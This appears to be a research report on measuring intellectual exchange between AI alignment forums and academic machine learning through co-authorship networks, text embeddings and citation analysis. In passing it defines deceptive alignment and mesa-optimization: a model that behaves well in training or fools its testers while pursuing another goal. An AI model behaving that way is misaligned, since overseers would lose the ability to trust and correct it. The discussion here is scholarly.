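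The low score doesn't contradict the finding that companies are insular, because the institutional network only records links between different institutions. A paper written entirely by Anthropic staff adds no links. The score describes which outside partners institutions choose, not how often they work with outsiders.

### What readers objected to

Several LessWrong readers thought 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that MATS and similar programmes accounted for 400 to 500 works, many of them missing from the collection. The students promised to check every link. Another reader suggested repeating the analysis on a much larger and less selective collection. The students agreed this would be an important test, but said they had avoided keyword searches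 because they feared distorting the picture of such a fragmented field.

josh l objected to the selection as well as the size. The collection reflected what LessWrong and the compilers of a few reading lists regard as canon, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone had around 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. josh l recommended adding a citation network. The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion and asked whose work would balance theirs. They had considered citations, but couldn't find a convincing way to allow for a paper's age, and thought that a citation was harder to interpret than a shared byline. They were studying who works together, not who influences whom.

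The objection about fellowships could change the main result. Programmes like MATS draw mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation. A paper from a fellowship then looks like a collaboration between a university and a company, and the programme is missing from the network. The students accepted that this might partly explain why universities appear so central.

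In the classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers described earlier, the ranking of organisations depends heavily on how papers are assigned. The compilers credited a fellowship programme even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments, but credited a company only if its staff had led the work. Under these rules, MATS came first with 48 papers, ahead of Google DeepMind with 42. When the compilers counted every affiliation instead, DeepMind had 107 papers and the large companies dominated the list.

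### Why one study finds separation and the other cohesion

The two studies are compatible because they divide researchers in different ways. Roytburg and Miller divide them by subject, into safety and ethics. The Columbia students look almost exclusively at safety researchers and divide them by workplace. Safety researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind could write together constantly but rarely write with anyone who studies algorithmic bias.

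The measures also differ. A network can have a homophily of 83% and still form one connected component, because a few links are enough to join two groups.

Neither division separates forum authors from other researchers. A weekly Alignment Forum poster and an adversarial-examples researcher who has never heard of the forum would both count as safety authors in one study, and might both count as academics in the other. High homophily among safety authors therefore isn't evidence that forum authors write mainly with each other, and the Columbia network isn't evidence that they write with outsiders, particularly since the students used the forums to find papers.

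The students hoped to add a comparison with another field to see whether AI safety is unusually well connected across sectors. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) offer a suitable method. They collected 127,065 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and compared the share that had both academic and industry authors with the share expected if authors had teamed up at random in teams of the same size. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked in industry, the expected share for teams of five would be 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or 67%.

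In every major subfield examined, academics and industry researchers wrote together less than this random-mixing baseline predicted. This isn't surprising, because the baseline assumes that people choose co-authors without regard to where they work, and people tend to write with colleagues. An analyst could calculate the same ratio for the 200 safety papers. A ratio closer to 1 than the one for AI as a whole would support the students' view of the field.

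### What has changed since 2020

Neither safety network shows whether researchers have become more or less separate, because each combines papers from all its years. The published version of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives annual totals of 510 papers for 2020, 1,871 for 2024, and 1,275 for 2025 (counted before the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings were available), but no annual figures for homophily or paths. The Columbia network covers eleven years, so a chain of co-authors can include a collaboration that ended in 2016.

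Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so someone could calculate homophily for successive periods. Overlapping three-year periods would work better than single years, in which the two-paper minimum would exclude someone who published one paper in 2021 and another in 2023. Each period also needs its own estimate of the homophily expected by chance. If safety authors' share of link ends rose from 50% to 80%, homophily under random mixing would rise from 50% to 68% even if nobody's preferences changed.

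The conference classification provides the best available evidence of change, although it measures affiliations rather than co-authorship. In 2026, 150 of 954 safety papers (16%) had a verified tie to a known safety organisation, programme or funder, compared with about a third in the earlier years combined. The number of papers with such ties has grown, but the number without them has grown faster. Some of the decline in share could be due to new organisations missing from the compilers' list, and the search missed ties mentioned only deep in an appendix.

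For AI as a whole, it is unclear whether collaboration between academia and industry is rising or falling, because many papers have unknown affiliations. Among the papers that Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, the share with both kinds of author fell from 30% in 2021 to 26% in 2025. But they couldn't classify 37% of the 2025 papers. When they checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand, they found more collaborations in 2025 than in 2021. Adjusting for the unclassified papers gives a share of about 26% in 2021 and 28% in 2025, but a sample of 50 is too small to show whether that rise is real.

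Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that the safety and ethics fields had become more similar over the years. This suggests that their subjects may have moved closer together, but that could happen without any increase in joint work, so the finding can't replace annual co-authorship figures.

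### How to match forum authors to paper authors

To find out whether forum authors form a separate group, an analyst would have to match forum accounts to the names on papers. Nobody appears to have published a study that does this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of their collection because posts usually lack useful metadata, which also makes matching difficult.

The analyst should first decide who counts as a forum author. Including everyone who has ever commented would be too broad, since that would count a professor who once corrected an error about their own paper. A reasonable rule might require three posts on AI, with link posts and announcements counted separately. A researcher who joined the forum in 2024 shouldn't count as a forum author on a paper from 2021, or the forum will appear to have contributed to work the researcher did before joining.

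The next problem is matching forum accounts to paper authors. Some users post under their full names, others give theirs in a profile or link to a personal website, and many use pseudonyms. A post announcing a paper often makes clear which of the paper's authors wrote the post, although an organisation's account may post for a whole team. Common names need a second piece of evidence, such as an employer or co-author that appears in both places. The analyst should check by hand a sample of the matches and a sample of the authors for whom the software found no match.

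Failing to identify some forum authors would make the group appear to co-author with each other less than they do. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 co-authorship links, 100 join two forum authors, 100 join a forum author to someone else, and 800 join two other researchers. Half of the links involving a forum author are therefore within the group. If an analyst missed 40% of the forum authors at random and counted them as other researchers, the measured share would fall to about 25%.

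| Invented links | True number | With 40% of forum authors missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Between two forum authors | 100 | 36 |
| Between a forum author and someone else | 100 | 108 |
| Between two other researchers | 800 | 856 |
| Share of forum authors' links that stay inside | 50% | 25% |

The measured share falls by half, although the network is the same. Users who hide their names probably also differ from those who don't. If people with academic careers are more likely to use their real names, the identified authors will seem better connected to the rest of machine learning than forum authors generally are.

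This approach would have an important advantage over the keyword labels because co-authors wouldn't automatically receive the same label. Whether someone has a forum account doesn't depend on whom they wrote a particular paper with. An analyst could mark the forum authors among all the authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection, then calculate homophily and betweenness for that division. The authors excluded for having only one paper would need a separate count, because they may include many people who recently moved from the forums into machine learning.

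## Tracing ideas through wording when no reference is given

A forum post by a pseudonymous author is hard to match to a paper, and a citation index will probably miss it, but an analyst can still compare its wording with that of papers. The analyst can measure how similar whole posts and papers are, or follow a distinctive phrase from one literature into the other. Both methods can reveal uncited connections, but two texts can resemble each other for many reasons besides borrowing.

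### How text comparison works

A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, that serves as its coordinates. Texts that the model treats as related end up close together. An algorithm such as k-means then sorts the texts into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The algorithm doesn't name the groups, so someone has to read part of each one and decide what its texts have in common.

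What "related" means depends on how the model learned. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, built a model for scientific papers and trained it on citations. Each training example had three papers: a starting paper, one that it cites, and one that it doesn't. The model's penalty for each example was:

penalty = max(distance to the cited paper − distance to the uncited paper + 1, 0)

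If the cited paper is 3 units from the starting paper and the uncited one is 3.5, the penalty is 0.5, and training adjusts the model to move the cited paper closer and the uncited one farther away. The penalty reaches zero once the uncited paper is at least one unit farther away than the cited one. Cohan and colleagues used about 684,000 examples. In roughly two out of five, the uncited paper was cited by one of the starting paper's references, which forced the model to learn finer distinctions than it would from random papers. The finished model needs only a title and an abstract, so it can place a paper that nobody has cited yet.

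### The 2022 map of posts and papers

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used SPECTER to put forum posts and arXiv papers on the same map. They downloaded the posts in March 2022, so the map shows the forums as they were before ChatGPT.

Their main analysis covers 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. For the papers, they started from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography and added papers from two other bibliographies, the *Alignment Newsletter*, and their own reading. They also collected 1,326 blog articles, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports and 23 books, plus about 28,000 LessWrong posts for comparison. They left these out of the map because the forum and arXiv were the two largest sources without much duplication and had a consistent format.

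SPECTER takes an abstract as input, but many posts lack one, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs of each post instead. The model converted each text into a vector of 768 numbers. They drew the map with UMAP, which reduces such vectors to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. They ran k-means on the original vectors rather than the two-dimensional map, and settled on five clusters, a choice they concede is partly subjective. They named the clusters based on the most prolific authors, then checked the names against the most frequent words.

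| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Most prolific author | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | arXiv |
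| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | Alignment Forum |

The last column gives only tendencies, because Kirchner and colleagues show the split between posts and papers in a chart without numbers. They also don't explain why the cluster sizes add up to 3,201 when there were only 2,845 posts and papers.

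Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Posts and papers tended to occupy different parts of the map, but with a gradual transition between them.

Kirchner and colleagues also noticed that their count of alignment papers on arXiv fell sharply after 2019 while the number of posts kept rising. Riedel and Deibel had seen a similar fall in technical papers in 2020. Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent papers, so they built a classifier to find more. They followed the references in the 707 alignment papers to 1,679 other arXiv papers that they didn't count as alignment research, and trained the classifier to tell the two sets apart by their SPECTER vectors. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's main AI section and added those that scored above 75%.

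The classifier found 4,621 such papers, about six and a half times the original number. With these included, arXiv papers grew as fast as forum posts, which supports the suspicion that the fall came from incomplete collection. But the classifier was not very accurate. Given one alignment paper and one from the contrast group, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance, but the 4,621 could include many papers that have little to do with alignment. They also chose the 75% cutoff for including papers partly by looking at how forum posts scored. The larger collection is therefore poorly suited to testing whether papers resemble posts, since it was selected partly for that resemblance.

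### Why a continuum isn't evidence of borrowing

We would expect a gradual transition between posts and papers whether or not forum authors and machine-learning researchers had exchanged ideas. Two people who write about learning human preferences will use many of the same words, even if neither has read the other. The 707 papers also came largely from bibliographies compiled by people close to the forums, so the papers were likely to share the forums' subjects.

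Some people also write both posts and papers. Paul Christiano is among the five most prolific authors in two clusters, one mostly on arXiv and one mostly on the forum. An author who posts an idea and later writes it up as a paper will produce two neighbouring points on the map, even if no one else has learned of the idea. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't show whether an idea moved from a post to a paper or from a paper to a post.

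SPECTER was trained on citations, so it places two texts close together when their wording resembles that of papers that cite each other. A post and a paper can therefore be close even though neither cites the other and neither author knows the other's work. Because their closeness is only a prediction about citations, it is not evidence of a hidden link between them.

SPECTER was also trained on the titles and abstracts of papers, but a forum post may open with an anecdote or a reply to an earlier post and say little about its main argument in the first paragraphs. Kirchner and colleagues show that their classifier labels most forum posts as alignment research, which suggests that the vectors capture the general subject. They don't test whether SPECTER places individual posts near the right papers.

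The partial separation between posts and papers is no easier to interpret. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) found that when texts from different sources are mixed, they often cluster by source instead of subject. For example, senators' tweets and bill summaries can fall into separate clusters even when both are about immigration. In a test with bill summaries and newspaper articles on 21 policy subjects, they measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common subject in their cluster. Removing the information about the source raised purity from 0.380 to 0.549 for one model, and all ten models improved.

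Their correction changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can identify a text's source better than by always guessing the most common one. Researchers could apply it to posts and papers, though Fan and colleagues tested neither SPECTER nor forum posts. Forum posts are more often theoretical and arXiv papers more often experimental, so removing everything that distinguishes the two sources would also remove part of the difference between theory and experiment. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can distort a text's content when content and source are related.

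Comparing dates would give better evidence. If papers borrow from posts, papers from 2021 should resemble posts from 2019 more than posts from 2023, and this gap should be larger than when the same papers are compared with other papers from 2019 and 2023. Even that wouldn't prove borrowing, because a post takes days to publish and a conference paper takes months. If a new language model led both forum authors and academics to study the same problem, the posts would appear first without having influenced the papers.

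### Comparing safety with ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 comparison of AI safety and AI ethics relied much less on the vectors. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and 1,397 more from the websites of selected organisations and researchers.

The researchers ran BERTopic, a topic model that groups similar abstracts and labels each group with its most distinctive terms. They considered the results too coarse for detailed comparison and used them only to help draft a list of risks and remedies. One researcher then read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists together.

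This produced seven problems that both fields study:

- AI systems that people can't interpret or explain
- poorly specified requirements for what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- lack of openness about training data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

The list is more informative than a map because each entry names a problem that somebody recognised in papers from both fields. But it rests on one person's judgement, and a second coder might have drawn the categories differently. Some entries also cover quite different work. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help people understand or challenge a decision and show who is accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers mostly want to understand a model's inner workings well enough to prevent the failure.

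Shared problems don't show that either field learned about them from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields are isolated, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them, and the same caution applies to the forums.

Safety and ethics abstracts grew more similar mainly because safety abstracts moved towards the average ethics abstract. This could mean that safety researchers increasingly study subjects that ethics researchers already covered. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making everyone's abstracts sound more alike.

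### Hidden citations

A single phrase can be easier to trace than the general subject of a text. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) defines a hidden citation as a clear mention of a discovery without a reference to the work that introduced it. For example, physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for an idea becoming such common knowledge that people stop citing its source.

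Earlier researchers looked for hidden citations by hand, one phrase at a time. Meng and colleagues automated the search with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds topics in text. They began with passages in which physicists cite a paper, and listed every pair of a phrase and the paper cited beside it. LDA sorted these pairs into topics. They then applied two rules:

- A phrase is a catchphrase for a topic if more than 95% of its occurrences belong to that topic.
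- A paper is foundational for a topic if it accounts for more than 5% of the topic's pairs.

For example, the phrase "quantum discord", a concept in quantum physics, occurred 1,919 times, and LDA put 1,916 of these (99.8%) in the same topic. A 2001 paper accounted for 2,091 of the topic's 9,742 pairs (21.5%). The phrase therefore counts as a catchphrase and the paper as foundational. Any paper that mentions "quantum discord" without citing a foundational paper on the topic contains a hidden citation.

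Meng and colleagues found 343 such topics in physics, with 880 foundational papers. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. They call this figure provisional because the method identifies topics and then has to divide the credit among individual papers. The results for whole topics are more secure. In four examples, hidden citations made up between 35% and 66% of the credit that the method could detect. When specialists checked 20 topics by hand and chose the foundational papers themselves, the algorithm had found nine out of ten of their choices.

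The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites its source fell by about 20% over 20 years. This chance was lower for topics that were mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61), but had almost no relation to how many citations a topic had (0.02). So if a forum term became common in machine learning, counting references to its source would probably become a less accurate way to measure its use.

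The method also found hidden citations in computer science, for terms such as "deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning). Meng and colleagues describe their computer science collection as 818,311 full-text papers, but in their supplement they count only 120,072 citing papers. The rest appear to be works that those papers cite.

This method would miss almost all forum posts. The cited work must have an identifier from arXiv or from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large index of scholarly papers, and an ordinary post has neither. If a term began in a post and later appeared in a preprint, the algorithm could link the term only to the preprint. The algorithm also learns which source a phrase belongs to from papers that cite that source. If nobody who used a forum term cited the post, the algorithm would find none of these hidden citations. To study forum terms, an analyst has to start from a known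 term and search by hand, as the earlier researchers did.

### The history of "mesa-optimization"

The term "mesa-optimization" is easy to trace because few people would invent such an odd word independently. An optimizer is a process that searches for whatever best meets some objective. Mesa-optimization occurs when one optimizer, such as the training process for a neural network, produces a model that is itself an optimizer, possibly with a different objective. The usual example, which also appears in the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Mesa-Optimization*, is evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it produced humans, who pursue many other goals.

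The idea is much older than the word. According to the entry's edit history, Wei Dai raised something similar on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, more than five years before LessWrong existed. The wiki Arbital had an article on "optimization daemons", probably from 2016, and others wrote about an "inner optimizer".

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described the new word as a neologism in the abstract of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which appeared on arXiv on 5 June 2019. They were therefore very likely the first to use it on arXiv. They also published the material as a series of forum posts at about the same time, so it makes little sense to ask whether the word began on the forum or in a preprint.

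The forums themselves mostly credit the preprint. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* calls it the primary reference for the concept. An earlier version of that wiki entry had no link to the preprint until an editor, Rob Bensinger, was surprised to find it missing. By Meng and colleagues' definition, that version contained a hidden citation, even though it was on the site where the concept had developed. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a blog post that explains the idea to a general audience, also uses the preprint as its main source.

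Research papers also vary in whether they cite a source for the term. Kirchner and colleagues mention the risks of learned optimization and cite the preprint, not the posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list mesa-optimization among the risks that almost only safety researchers study, with no reference beside the term. They also used it as a category and assigned it 14 times, although a paper can fall into the category without containing the word. Nobody seems to have counted how common either practice is in peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. The physics study can't be used for this because its arXiv data end in January 2019, four months before the word appeared there.

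An analyst could make the count fairly easily by collecting every refereed paper that contains "mesa-optimization" or "mesa-optimizer" and checking what each one cites for the term. Suppose there are 40 such papers, of which 24 cite only the preprint, 3 only a forum post, and 5 only a later survey, while 8 cite nothing for the term.

| Invented measure | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cite a forum post | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
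| Hidden citations, if either version counts as the source | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| Hidden citations, if only the posts count as the source | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

The second figure is a fairer measure of machine learning's unacknowledged debt to the forums than the last, because 24 of those 37 papers gave full credit to Hubinger and colleagues by citing the preprint. Both figures also leave out Wei Dai and the Arbital article, because a search for the new word can't detect their part in the idea's history.

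### When a shared term misleads

Two groups can coin the same term independently. This is unlikely with "mesa-optimization" but quite possible with "deceptive alignment", which combines two ordinary words. On the forums, the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal. A researcher who has never heard of the forum discussions could easily use it for any system that only appears to share its users' aims. The analyst would have to read the passage around each use, and ideally find a second sign of contact, such as a shared example or a reference to a related post.

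A term can also change its meaning as it spreads. According to Kirchner and colleagues, "alignment problem" originally meant the problem of pointing an AI in a direction, but "AI alignment research" now covers the entire field. A 2026 paper on making a chatbot more polite might call its subject alignment and owe only that label to the early forum posts. Counting such papers as evidence of influence would greatly exaggerate the forums' role, at least if "influence" means that the research would have been different without them. "Alignment" would also fail the 95% rule for catchphrases, because machine-learning researchers use the word for other things, such as matching words between a sentence and its translation.

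Finally, most users of a term may learn it through a paper. In three of the four physics examples, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the foundational paper. Often that other work was a review or a book. A machine-learning researcher could likewise learn "mesa-optimization" from a survey, cite the survey, and never visit either forum. The analyst could follow the references from the survey to the preprint and then to any earlier posts. That would show a possible route for the idea, though the researcher may have needed only the term.

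## What citation measures can show about intellectual dependence

One body of research depends intellectually on another if it would have been different without the other's ideas. A machine-learning researcher who picked up the word "mesa-optimization" from a survey might have taken a whole research question from the forums or just a label, and citation counts and searches for the word don't distinguish these cases. A claim of intellectual dependence combines at least four narrower claims that need different evidence.

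### Four claims about dependence

The simplest claim is that an idea appeared on a forum before it appeared anywhere else. Dates settle this, and citation counts are nearly useless for it. An older text from elsewhere would count against the claim, as Wei Dai's 2003 mailing-list message does for mesa-optimization. The analyst also needs to know when each site opened. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, the forum's beta version was announced on 10 July 2018, so a paper from that June can't have taken anything from it, though its authors could have read LessWrong or the Agent Foundations Forum. Even if an idea did appear first on a forum, that is little proof that later work drew on it, since some ideas will have appeared early in posts that hardly anybody read.

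A stronger claim is that later authors took the idea from the forum. References, hidden citations and shared wording are all relevant, but the best evidence would be a passage crediting a forum post for the paper's question or method. Documented evidence that the idea came from outside the forums would count against the claim. For example, the reward-learning papers on CSET's map rely on work on inverse reinforcement learning from 2000 and 2004, before LessWrong existed.

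It is much harder to show that those authors wouldn't have reached the idea without the forum. No citation measure tests this directly, because a paper can credit a post for something its authors were about to work out anyway. Independent discovery counts against dependence. If a group with no contact with the forums published the same idea a year later, the forums probably gave the field the idea about a year sooner. But the lack of a second discovery is weak evidence for dependence, because hardly anyone can discover an idea independently once it is widely known.

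The last claim is that the field still relies on the forum community for new ideas. Total citation counts are misleading because old posts keep collecting citations. Suppose papers from 2020 cite forum posts 100 times, with 70 of those citations going to posts less than three years old. Papers from 2026 cite forum posts 300 times, with 60 going to posts that recent. Citations to the forums have tripled, but the field is using slightly less new work from them. That would count against continuing reliance, unless new forum ideas now reach papers mainly through preprints. The falling share of conference safety papers with ties to known safety organisations is also evidence against it, but affiliations don't show where a paper's ideas came from.

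### Why authors cite

Whether references are good evidence of borrowing depends on why people give them. Robert Merton saw a reference as a way to acknowledge an intellectual debt. Scientists make their findings public, and their colleagues give them recognition in return. Norman Kaplan, in a 1965 essay on the norms of citation, treated citing as a social device for dealing with property rights and priority in science. If they were right, reference counts measure intellectual debts, though incompletely.

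Nigel Gilbert proposed a different explanation in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977). He argued that authors want readers to accept their results, so they cite papers that readers already consider important and correct. A reference is then evidence of what the author expects readers to respect, which may not be what the author learned most from.

The two theories make different predictions about forum posts. On Merton's view, a researcher who took an idea from LessWrong should cite the post regardless of its reputation. On Gilbert's view, she will look for a preprint or book that her reviewers are more likely to respect, though she may cite the post when she writes for the forum. An analyst could test this by comparing conference papers with the forum posts in which the same authors announced them. If researchers regularly credit earlier posts in the announcements but not in the papers, the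 difference in audience is a likely reason, since the work and its history are the same.

Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, reviewed studies of why scientists cite. The studies varied widely in design, their results could hardly be replicated, and many had methodological weaknesses. The review still found evidence that scientists' motives aren't so varied or random that citations stop being a reliable measure of impact. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) published an update under the same main title, covering 41 studies from 2006 to 2018. Most of the empirical work still starts from one of the two theories.

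The conclusion about motives is less reassuring for forum posts than for journal articles. Random reasons for citing or not citing tend to cancel out over thousands of papers, but a widespread reluctance to cite LessWrong lowers every count. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

*The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (Bornmann, 2013) argues that a publication's references are better evidence about that publication than the citations it receives. This favours starting with a sample of machine-learning papers and reading their reference lists. Counting citations to famous forum posts will produce some large numbers, but it won't show what share of machine-learning papers cite those posts.

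### Low counts and obliteration by incorporation

Obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes too familiar to cite, happens gradually. When the idea is new, authors cite its source because readers may not know it. Surveys and textbooks then explain it, and later authors cite those. Eventually authors use the idea's name without a citation.

| Invented figures | Papers using the idea | Share citing its source | Citations |
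|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 2 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Year 5 | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Year 10 | 800 | 5% | 40 |

Between years 5 and 10, citations fall by a third while the number of papers using the idea rises more than fivefold. Someone measuring influence by citations alone would wrongly conclude that interest was fading. Papers can therefore depend heavily on forum work even if they rarely cite it.

A low citation count may mean that there was no intellectual dependence. It shouldn't be assumed to reflect obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that papers stop citing its source. Obliteration requires an earlier period in which people did cite the source. If papers never cited a forum post, even when the idea was new and needed explaining, then their authors either avoided citing it or learned the idea somewhere else. To check for such a period, analysts need the number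 of papers citing the post each year, divided by the number that used the idea.

Navaie's account of alignment research shows how a forum can be left out of a field's history. He credits Nick Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014 with first describing alignment as a preventive agenda separate from the development of more capable AI, and says that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) and Amodei and colleagues (2016) developed it further. He names no forum post, although LessWrong had hosted discussion of AI for years. Bostrom's 2014 book does discuss proposals by Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, so Yudkowsky may have influenced Navaie's paper indirectly. But the best known of those proposals, coherent extrapolated volition, dates from 2004, before LessWrong existed, so that influence would be Yudkowsky's and not the forum's.

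### When a high count exaggerates dependence

References can also suggest more dependence than there is, because some are perfunctory. Navaie cites the 2019 preprint by Hubinger and colleagues alongside two experimental papers as evidence that AI systems may behave deceptively or adversarially, although the preprint is mostly a theoretical argument. The reference shows that he knows the preprint and thinks it relevant, but not that his proposals would have been different without it.

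Critical references are harder to interpret. A sentence that dismisses a forum post in passing is weak evidence of dependence. But a paper written to refute a post might not exist without it, so its authors depend on the forum for their question even though they reject the post's answer. An analyst who excluded all critical references would lose some of the clearest cases of dependence.

When authors cite their own posts, they may have used the forum only to record their ideas in public. The community contributed if commenters corrected those ideas or suggested an experiment, but an analyst would have to read the comments to find out.

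Suppose machine-learning papers contain 200 references to forum posts. Sixty are self-citations, 80 appear in lists of background reading, and 15 are brief dismissals. In the other 45, the paper takes a question, method or definition from the post or argues against it at length. These 45 references (22.5%) are the best evidence of intellectual dependence. Two people should classify the passages independently, asking whether the paper would have needed a different question or argument without the post. The papers' authors could check the classifications, though their memories will be imperfect.

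Overcounting and undercounting are unlikely to cancel out. Self-citations raise the count of citations to forum posts among people who write on the forums, while reluctance to cite posts probably lowers it most among people who want to distance themselves from the forums. Comparing the two groups would then exaggerate the difference between them.

### What natural language processing cites

Scholars have studied citations between established academic fields in far more detail. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. It covered about 77,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, with 3.1 million references from those papers and 1.8 million citations to them. A classifier with 86% accuracy had sorted the citing and cited papers into 23 broad fields.

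Computer science received 81.8% of NLP's references, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. To summarise such changes, Wahle and colleagues used an index of diversity:

diversity = 1 − sum over fields of (share of references that go to the field)²

The index is 0 if all references go to one field, and 0.5 if they are split equally between two. The abstract reports a fall from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022 without giving the direction of the citations, but the body of the paper gives 0.31 as the final value for citations that NLP receives. For the references NLP makes, Wahle and colleagues report a fall of only 0.18, or about 30%, which would leave the index near 0.42. That is too high if one field receives 83% of references, because the index then can't exceed 1 − 0.83², or 0.31, unless the two calculations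 treated papers with several field labels differently. NLP clearly became less diverse in what it cites, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

They also compared NLP with other fields by taking the share of references that NLP gives to a subject and subtracting the average share across the 23 fields. Psychology is the third most cited subject outside computer science in NLP papers, but it scores −5 percentage points because other fields cite it much more. This correction is useful, but subtraction works badly for a very small target like the forums. If safety papers gave 2% of their references to forum posts and machine learning as a whole gave 0.1%, the difference would be only 1.9 points, even though safety papers would be citing the forums at 20 times the rate.

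The share of references in NLP papers that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues interpret this as growing insularity. But there were few NLP papers to cite in 1980, and by 2022 the share had only reached the average for all fields. NLP's references also became less diverse, which is better evidence of insularity because the average diversity of references across the 23 fields rose slightly over the same period.

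NLP also gives far more references than it receives citations, but this isn't necessarily a sign of intellectual debt, since Wahle and colleagues found the same imbalance in all 23 fields. In a closed collection, every reference given is also a citation received, so the fields couldn't all show this imbalance. It must therefore come partly from how the dataset handles papers outside the labelled fields. A comparison of forum posts and papers could easily show a similar imbalance if the index covers one side better.

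Linguistics' share of NLP's references outside computer science fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020. NLP may have needed linguistics less. Or, as Wahle and colleagues suggest for outside fields generally, authors may have cited NLP papers that drew on outside work and not felt the need to cite the originals. Even with three million references and an established archive, the counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Wahle and colleagues call citations a rough indicator of influence and warn that some cited works matter far more than others. A complete count of references to forum posts would have the same limits.

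### Three explanations for few forum references

If a proper count found few forum references in machine-learning papers, one explanation would be that forum ideas shaped the field but papers under-cite them. Mesa-optimization is the best example of such an idea. Authors' reasons for leaving posts out can only explain why evidence would be missing. Showing this influence requires positive evidence for each idea, such as an early post, a distinctive term and an author who remembers reading the post.

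The opposite explanation is that academic researchers had their own sources and the forums were marginal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that university researchers developed many of the basic methods of machine learning, including backpropagation and reinforcement learning. The separation of CSET's technical clusters from its AI risk cluster, #54141, fits this explanation, as does the practical need for safe systems. One researcher, quoted in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a house-cleaning robot that is rewarded for removing dust. It might throw out dusty valuables or rip apart a couch cushion to find more dust inside. Anyone trying to sell such a robot would have to specify its goals better, even if they had never read LessWrong.

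This argument is strongest for robustness and for goals whose failures show up in ordinary use. It is weaker for a system that has learned to deceive its testers by behaving well, because a company has little reason to look for that problem until somebody suggests it could occur.

Forum authors and academics might also have drawn on the same sources. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly efficient machines could come to dominate people. Two authors who start from Wiener can reach similar conclusions without reading each other.

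Alignment forum contributors and machine-learning researchers are often the same people. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote for the forums and co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If that preprint drew on the forum community, it may partly have drawn on his own ideas. If shared authors explain most of the connection, forum references should become much rarer once the analyst removes self-citations and papers with a forum author.

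The available evidence favours different explanations for different topics. Independent academic sources explain most of the work on adversarial examples well, while the forums likely influenced work on mesa-optimization. Shared authors most plausibly explain much of the work on learning human preferences that appeared both on the forums and on arXiv.

### How much did academics contribute on their own?

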